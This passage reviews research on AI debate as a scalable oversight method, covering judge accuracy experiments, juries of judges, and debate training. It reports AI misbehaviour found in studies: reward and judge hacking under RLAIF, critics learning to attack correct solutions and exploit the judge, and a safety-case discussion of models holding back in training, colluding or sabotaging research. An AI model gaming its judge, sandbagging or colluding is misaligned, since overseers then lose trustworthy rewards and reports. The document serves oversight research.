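Access to a hidden story is only one kind of advantage that an AI system could have over its supervisor. A debater can often give the judge the missing information by quoting a sentence, but a quotation can't settle a dispute about a long chain of reasoning. The use of stories may explain why Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, while Barnes and Christiano did in their physics debates. The judges of the story debates also read each one in full, so the experiments don't test the claim that a judge can settle a huge question by following a single path through it.

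Khan and colleagues recommended hiding the text from the judge partly because debate had not helped their judges in trials without a hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review other researchers' experiments without hidden texts, in which debate no longer consistently beat a judge who answered alone. Later researchers also trained debaters instead of choosing among drafts. Judges became more accurate in some of these experiments, but in at least one the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's errors.

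## Debates without hidden information

Irving and colleagues designed debate for a judge who can see the whole question but cannot work out the answer. Such a judge can also try to answer alone, and two persuasive debaters may confuse the judge into a worse answer. Experiments on this case therefore need to compare debate with the judge's unaided answers as well as with consultancy.

### Nine tasks and four judges

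Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind made both comparisons in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using 128 questions from each of nine collections. In three collections, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, as in the story debates. The other six had no hidden information. Five of them had text questions on mathematics, formal logic, college subjects, advanced science and popular misconceptions, and the sixth used images. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one. Gemini Pro 1.5 played both debaters, and four models each served as the judge.

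On the text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped only one of the four judges.

| Judge | Strength compared with the debaters | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Much weaker | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Weaker | Higher |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Weaker | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | The same model | Lower |

Debate made no significant difference on the image questions. It beat consultancy on every kind of task, but half of the consultants had to defend a wrong answer. When the experimenters hid an article from the judges, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, although all four did best when they could read the article.

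Kenton and colleagues thought that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn from the debates, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had nothing to learn from copies of itself. The two judges between them in strength are the most relevant to supervising a stronger system, and they gained little or nothing from the debates. But this may be because companies tune their models to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them. Judges also did no better, and often worse, when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, perhaps because they then ignored the debaters' better reasoning.

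Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts in Khan and colleagues' story debates, and Kenton and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect when an article was hidden from the judge. When the judge could see everything, the choice of debating model hardly mattered. Choosing the most persuasive of four drafts didn't noticeably improve accuracy either, which is a mildly bad sign for training, since training also selects for persuasion.

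### Debaters who choose their answers

Kenton and colleagues also tested Roger's open consultancy, in which the consultant picks the answer to defend, and a matching form of debate. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it would give if asked directly, and the other has to oppose it. They reused existing conversations in which the assigned answer matched the model's own, rather than running new ones. Gemini Pro 1.5 preferred the right answer on 84% of the text questions without hidden information and 71% of the image questions.

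In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as often when it had chosen a wrong answer as when it had chosen a right one. In open debate, they rejected wrong choices much more often and right choices a little more often. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right on 84 of 100 questions. A judge who always accepts its answer is right 84 times and rewards all 16 errors. A judge who, after a debate, accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects half of the wrong ones is also right about 84 times, but rewards only eight errors. The second judge is arguably better for training, because a model learns from whatever the judge rewards.

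### A critic who knows better than the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a measurable condition to explain why debate helped some judges and not others. In their version, one model writes an answer and argues for it. A critic, a copy of the same model, says whether the answer is correct and why. The judge then labels the answer right or wrong. The critic is free to agree, so neither model has to argue against its own assessment. The baseline, open consultancy, leaves out the critic.

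They used 976 programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. The judge saw the problem and the proposed answer in full. They scored verdicts by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge who approves everything scores badly. They also read samples of the verdicts to see whether the judge had checked the answer itself. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done so.

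| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
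| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings, where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It made no significant difference in the last two, where the critic was about as good as the judge. The debater solved more problems than the judge in all five pairings, so having a stronger debater was not enough to make debate help.

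The judge's behavior differed in the same way. In the last two pairings, the judge checked answers much less often once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues described these judges as treating the critic's argument as testimony to summarize, when they should have treated it as a claim to verify. Jurors often have to weigh testimony because they cannot go back and watch the event. The verifier in an interactive proof accepts nothing without a check, and the judges who gained from debate behaved similarly. They could do so because a counterexample to a program or to a proposed rule is quick to test. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics can also help with research proposals and experimental designs, but they haven't tested this.

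Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, they approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. Nearly all of the effect was due to the critic's opening statement, and removing the later exchanges left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. These disputes therefore never needed the long process of narrowing the disagreement down to a single step that the 2018 theorem relies on.

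Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the pairings that gained from debate were also the most capable. Wording also matters, since the gain in the first pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler instruction to the judge.

### Judges with strong opinions

The judges in these experiments had no stake in the answer, but people often come to a question with a view. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which Americans disagree strongly. They collected 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. From 650 volunteers they selected 34 with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 skeptics. Each judge rated a claim true or false, talked to two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o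 consultant for three rounds, and then rated the claim again. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues stress that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for skeptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant). But debate improved both groups by about seven points. The advantages differ because consultancy harmed the mainstream judges and helped the skeptics. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned it about 60% of the time. An opponent was therefore useful mainly as protection against a persuasive consultant arguing for the wrong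 answer. In Thibaut, Walker and Lind's mock trial, the opposing reader also gave students some protection against their own expectations.

Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate than consultancy did. The Brier score measures the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges averaged 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than if they had always said 50%.

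Rahman and colleagues gave the debaters and consultants reference sources to cite, so these judges did lack some information. The debates may have helped partly by giving them that information, as quotations did in the story debates.

### Unfamiliar science

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues published the largest test so far of whether debate changes mistaken beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know about, such as mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in each pair. The false statements about a topic all fit one mistaken general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, when in fact it limited an existing market.

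Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. Neither had a hidden text or a list of the right answers. The researchers recruited 507 people, about half of whom started with the mistaken general belief. Each person judged one case, choosing a statement before and after the arguments.

| What people saw | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
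| One consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, followed by a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Only the debate group's rise in accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%, was statistically significant. It shows that debate moved people towards the truth, but it probably makes the effect look larger than it was, because the debate group happened to start about ten points below the consultancy group. People who start below 50% would improve even if a debate only made them unsure enough to guess. Comparing final accuracy is safer. People were right nearly nine points more often after a debate than after a consultancy, though they were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

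The third row reports a test of whether people had learned about the topic or only the answer to one question. Their accuracy on the related claim was almost the same as on the debated claim but not significantly above chance, so this is weak evidence that the correction carries over.

Judges who were more confident were correct more often. Carro and colleagues pooled these verdicts with those of people who had read a debate before a group discussion, and 61.3% were correct. Among judges who were at least 75% confident, 74% were correct. A developer who collects human verdicts for training could keep only the confident ones, but this would discard most of them. Raising the threshold to 85% kept about 28% of the verdicts and increased accuracy by only one more percentage point.

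### Model judges in place of people

Researchers like model judges because they are cheap. Carro and colleagues analyzed more than 75,000 model verdicts and 507 human ones, and found that the same debates affected the two kinds of judge very differently.

| Judge | Accuracy before a debate | Accuracy after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
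| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The stronger models probably knew most of the facts from their training data, so the debaters could tell them little. The smallest judge in the table lost almost 25 points and ended slightly below chance, which suggests that it could not evaluate the arguments. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell significantly after a consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Carro and colleagues suggested that debate works best when the debaters are ahead of the judge, but not so far ahead that the judge can't follow them. Kenton and colleagues had found the same pattern. The human judges in the experiment gained the most, although the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest, so whether the judge is a person or a model seems to matter as well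 as the size of the gap.

To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold false beliefs but revise them if the arguments were strong enough. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate but rose from 11% to 21% after a consultancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after a debate. Some of these results may reflect how models handle conflicting instructions, which would make them weak evidence of how people change their minds.

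Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, location and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. With these personas, GPT-4o was right 77% to 79% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. GPT-4o agreed with the human judge of the same debate 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree 58% of the time. The personas therefore made GPT-4o more accurate without reproducing the human judges' errors, which a supervisor would need to know about.

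Studies also disagree about whether people or models judge better. People beat model judges in Khan and colleagues' story experiments, whereas Carro and colleagues' unprompted models were more accurate than people because they already knew the subject. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier study led by Carro, used only a model judge and warned that such a judge may be a poor substitute for a person on subjective questions, where the judge's prior beliefs matter most. Experiments with model judges can show whether one model could supervise another, but not how well debate will work for people.

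### Several judges instead of one

Half of Rahman and colleagues' judges were skeptics by design, whereas a court tries to keep out jurors who have already made up their minds. The theorem behind debate assumes a judge who makes no errors, but the single judges in the two human experiments were still wrong between 30% and 42% of the time after a debate.

How much a judge's errors matter depends on whether they are random or systematic. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues that random errors should average out over training, and that systematic ones, such as a bias that debaters can exploit, are the danger. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Suppose that nearly everyone shares a misconception about one claim in a hundred. A randomly chosen question will rarely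 depend on such a claim, but a dishonest debater who decides how to split up an argument can make the argument depend on one. Kovařík and Carey had already compared this to finding a bug in the human judge.

Repetition protects the verifier in an interactive proof because her errors are independent, but people who share a misconception give the same wrong answer every time. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore proposed juries whose members differ from each other. Irving and colleagues had suggested a majority vote, which does not ensure that the members differ.

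The classic argument for juries goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. *When Consensus Acquits* explains that the standard theory assumes each juror receives an independent signal about the truth. If each juror is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time with three jurors and about 71% with seven. But if each is right only 40% of the time, because most people share a false belief, the majority is right about 35% of the time with three jurors and 29% with seven, so a larger jury is more likely to be wrong.

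Carro and colleagues combined people's individual verdicts into group votes. Simple majorities chose the right statement 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. When each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant, but most of the improvement came from the debates. Individual verdicts in the same pool were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so simple voting added about one percentage point and confidence-weighted voting about four.

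In another condition, as in real juries, people discussed the case before deciding. Groups of two to four talked about the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after the discussion. When people instead discussed it with two language models, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%. Neither change was significant.

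Voting did not significantly help panels of models. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of them instructed to hold a false belief, simple voting gave 50.5% accuracy before a debate and 53.8% after it, and weighted voting gave 52.5% and 55.3%. Seven copies did no better than three. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Accuracy fell most in panels that began with a correct majority, because judges in the minority tended to give in. In panels of three copies without a consensus rule, a minority judge with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while one with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time.

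Discussion helped only when the panel was large and mixed. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, with distinct personas, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, and judges with the right answer now kept it more often than judges with the wrong one. This supports the case for diversity, but the experiment changed models and personas together, so either could explain the gain. It also didn't test voting in mixed panels, the arrangement closest to Condorcet's argument.

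A jury can only cancel out biases that its members don't share, and serving on one doesn't make them experts. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement and limited expertise as separate bottlenecks in human supervision. A jury of laypeople still depends on the debaters to explain the subject.

None of these experiments tested a jury against an opponent looking for its weaknesses. Carro and colleagues' debaters defended fixed statements and did not know what the judges believed. Their results show how juries perform on average, whereas Voudouris, Witte and Akata were concerned with the worst claim a dishonest debater could steer the judges towards.

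## Training models by debate

Most debate experiments measure whether a debate helps a judge reach the right verdict. But debate is meant to be a training method, in which the verdict is also used to update the debaters. Courtroom trials offer little guidance here, because verdicts aren't used to train the lawyers. The theorem behind debate assumes perfect debaters and doesn't cover how to produce them.

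### What training has to deliver

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explained how a proof about a debate protocol can justify training by self-play. If the proof holds, the debater with the right answer can expect a higher reward than its opponent, even with limited computing power. But training still has to find the honest strategy. The debaters must come close to equilibrium, because lying is rewarded when the opponent cannot yet refute the lie. They must also stay there without forgetting how to refute lies, which Irving and colleagues feared might happen. Finally, exploiting the judge's mistakes must not become an easier way to win than being right.

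Reward hacking means learning to earn more reward without doing the task better, by exploiting errors in how the reward is calculated. It is called judge hacking when the reward is a judge's verdict. Judge hacking is a known problem in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which developers use for tasks that no program can score. In RLAIF, one language model produces answers, a second one rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. No opponent points out bad answers, so RLAIF is a natural baseline for debate training.

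### Better debaters and more accurate verdicts

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge could not see. The model first learned from transcripts of earlier debates by people and GPT-4, then debated copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from both. Training favored the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

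The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the researchers had tuned on human verdicts because the standard version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. They did not use the correct answers to reward the debaters.

During training, the model's win rate against versions from other stages of training rose from 31% to 67%. On 433 test questions, the judge was about four percentage points more accurate after debates between copies of the fully trained model than after debates between copies of the starting model. The researchers also trained consultants. The judge sided with them 50% of the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate.

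The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as the starting model did. They also convinced GPT-4o, a judge they had not trained with. Across the stages of training, debaters' win rates with the tuned judge and with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests they had partly learned what convinces one particular judge.

This is good evidence that training against an opponent changes what a model learns, although four points is a small gain. Anthropic's earlier attempt with Claude 2 found no strong effect. Both experiments used stories hidden from the judge, so a debater could help the judge simply by quoting more.

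### Reward hacking in mathematics

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) removed the hidden information in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. At Google DeepMind, they trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge alone could solve about 67% of the test questions. The model's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

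In the debate version, the model wrote a solution, and a copy of it then wrote a critique. The judge read both and gave eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. If it accepted the answer in six of them, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards from both roles trained the same model. The RLAIF baseline had no critic. A third version took its reward from a program that compared each answer with the correct one, which shows roughly the best result a judge could produce.

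| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new questions | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution (RLAIF) | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique (debate) | 74.7% | Holds |
| Program checks the answer | 77.3% | Roughly level |

Training by debate closed about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and training on correct answers. This two-point gain over RLAIF is less certain than it looks, because Kenton and colleagues compared only four debate runs with three baseline runs and treated several attempts at the same question as independent.

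The difference after the peak matters more, because under RLAIF the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Developers who don't know the right answers would see only the reward, so they could not tell when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues measured judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge's verdicts are all correct and about 0 if they are no better than chance. Let a be the number of right answers the judge accepts, b the wrong answers it accepts, c the right answers it rejects and d the wrong answers it rejects. The coefficient is (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c)).

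In an invented example, a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, giving a coefficient of 0.69. If further training leads the judge to accept all 70 right answers and 27 of the wrong ones, the model's reward rises from 69% to 97% while the coefficient falls to 0.27. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily under RLAIF and stayed stable for much longer under debate.

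Kenton and colleagues paired solvers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training to test whether the debaters were still learning or had started to forget. Solvers improved until about 40% of the way through training, and critics until about 25%. After that, win rates stayed fairly steady, with no clear sign of either side losing a skill and regaining it. This is the best evidence so far against Irving and colleagues' worry about forgetting, though it comes from one kind of task.

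The researchers also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict. RLAIF then went wrong faster, and debate with one critique also did worse, but letting the solver answer the critique brought accuracy back almost to the level with the normal judge. In another test, they instructed the solver to give wrong answers, but training overrode this. Accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction, probably because solving the problem was the easier way to win.

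### A critic that wins too often

The critic could also hack the judge. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, it won almost every debate. A blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, adds that accuracy collapsed in these runs. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

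This is evidence against the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for this judge and these rules. Another experiment gave similar evidence. Kenton and colleagues found that a critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong well when they rewarded it for doing so, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

Unlike a debater in the 2018 game, the critic cannot choose its side, and it gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects the solution, even a correct one. One version of the instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but training taught it to attack them anyway. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this because only the solver's first answer matters after training. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty.

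Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment in which another group trained Qwen3-30B on easier mathematics questions. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge. With a much smaller judge, debate produced more accurate solutions than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on correct answers. After about 50 steps, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The solver still improved, presumably because a correct solution remained its best chance of winning. The group ran each version only once, but the result shows that solutions can become more accurate without the judge's verdicts doing so.

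The critic may not need training. The research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. The group then gave more weight to the solutions that a weaker judge preferred. On programming questions, this selection made solutions less accurate when there was no critic, but adding a critic removed the effect. Selecting the most effective critiques as well made no measurable difference.

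By contrast, in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not train alongside the solver were no better than RLAIF. Selecting among drafts may be too weak a test, because a fixed critic may work only until the solver learns to get past it. Arcadia Alignment used just 28 questions in its main analysis and acknowledged that its method could miss small benefits from a better critic.

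### The judge's ability or the gap

Kenton and colleagues wrote that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it trains. If the gap between them is the cause, a human judge will become easier to exploit with each new generation of models, but if the judge's own ability matters more, developers could protect training by improving the judge.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations by training two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school-level word problems. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and did not see the correct answers. None of the 12 pairings of model and judge included a critic.

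Wang measured a judge's ability before training by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right solution above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. He measured the depth of hacking by how much the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions had risen by late in training, as a percentage of the largest possible rise. For example, a judge that accepts 16% of wrong solutions at first and 47% later has a depth of 37%. The table shows five of the judges that trained the smaller model.

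| Judge | AUC before training | Depth of hacking | Answers accepted, before → after | Correct answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 98% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 82% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 37% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 67% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 85% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

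Across all 12 pairings, more able judges were hacked less (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation between depth and the gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could easily be zero. Size alone did not prevent hacking, since the three largest judges in the table differ widely in how much they were hacked.

Wang had also chosen two comparisons in advance. In one, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5-billion model than the 7-billion judge had over the 1.5-billion model. If the size of the lead determined how quickly hacking developed, the 3-billion judge should have taken longer to reach the halfway point of hacking. Instead, it took about 26 steps and the 7-billion judge took about 90. The second comparison also went against the gap explanation, as the judge with the larger lead took 19 steps and the other took 37.

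Wang concluded that 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of a judge's ability from the effect of the gap. His study also provides little evidence about the case that matters most for scalable oversight, in which the judge is weaker than the model it trains. Only one judge was smaller than its model, and it solved the problems about as well as the model did. The Gemini experiment cannot separate the two effects either, because weakening a judge lowers its ability and widens the gap at the same time.

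No pairing raised average accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points at any stage. When rewarded for correct answers, the larger model gained about five points, so its lack of progress came from the judge's reward. The smaller model made no clear gain even when rewarded for correct answers.

### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worked out what such an argument would look like for a model trained by debate. They imagined an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacenter with no outside connection and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the datacenter. The main danger they considered is sabotage,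 such as faked results. Debate also judges the agent's work during use, and the developers keep training it on the verdicts. The argument has four parts:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction small during use.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few mistakes.

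For example, suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and errs in 0.1% of them, making about ten mistakes. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the agent uses every mistake as part of a plan. For the argument to hold, successful sabotage must require many more than ten bad actions, and the agent must be unable to spread a plan over several runs.

Each part depends on assumptions, and the evidence for them is uneven.

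| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Training finds an equilibrium | Some: win rates settled in the mathematics experiment, but accuracy stayed below what training on correct answers achieved |
| The models do not hold back during training | None for models that hold back deliberately |
| Arguments with flaws too hard to find do not win | A theorem for prover-estimator debate, with trouble in practice |
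| Small errors about parts of an argument do not change its conclusion | None for the questions that matter |
| Human verdicts have few systematic errors | Mixed: debate improves human verdicts in some experiments, but many remain wrong |
| A model judge reproduces human verdicts | Mixed: tuning on human verdicts helps, but Carro and colleagues found that the same debates affected people and models differently |
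| Continued training keeps errors rare during use | A mathematical argument, but no test with debate |
| The setting tolerates some mistakes | Reasoning about the design only |

Holding back means avoiding a strategy so that training cannot reinforce it. A critic might never use a good objection that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues call it a major gap that there is no way to rule this out. The solver that abandoned its instruction to give wrong answers is only weak evidence against this risk, since a model that follows a prompt is not hiding anything from its trainers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton pointed out that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win, so they assume that the models are not misaligned enough to collude when training begins.

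Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind, has also had a discouraging first test. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on it with reinforcement learning and reported misaligned incentives, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

There is more support for the narrower requirement that debate should help a weak judge give more accurate rewards than it would after hearing only one side. Elasky and colleagues found this in three of their five pairings, but they did not train the models. The mathematics experiment showed that the advantage can survive training if developers limit the critic. Both studies used tasks with checkable answers, unlike the research the imagined agent would have to do.

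Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument is not strong with current techniques. It also covers only uses in which single mistakes do little damage. Where one bad action could be catastrophic, retraining afterwards comes too late, and the argument fails if a model behaves well in training but not in use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment more broadly. Established safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while work on alignment has mostly used them to justify a system after development.
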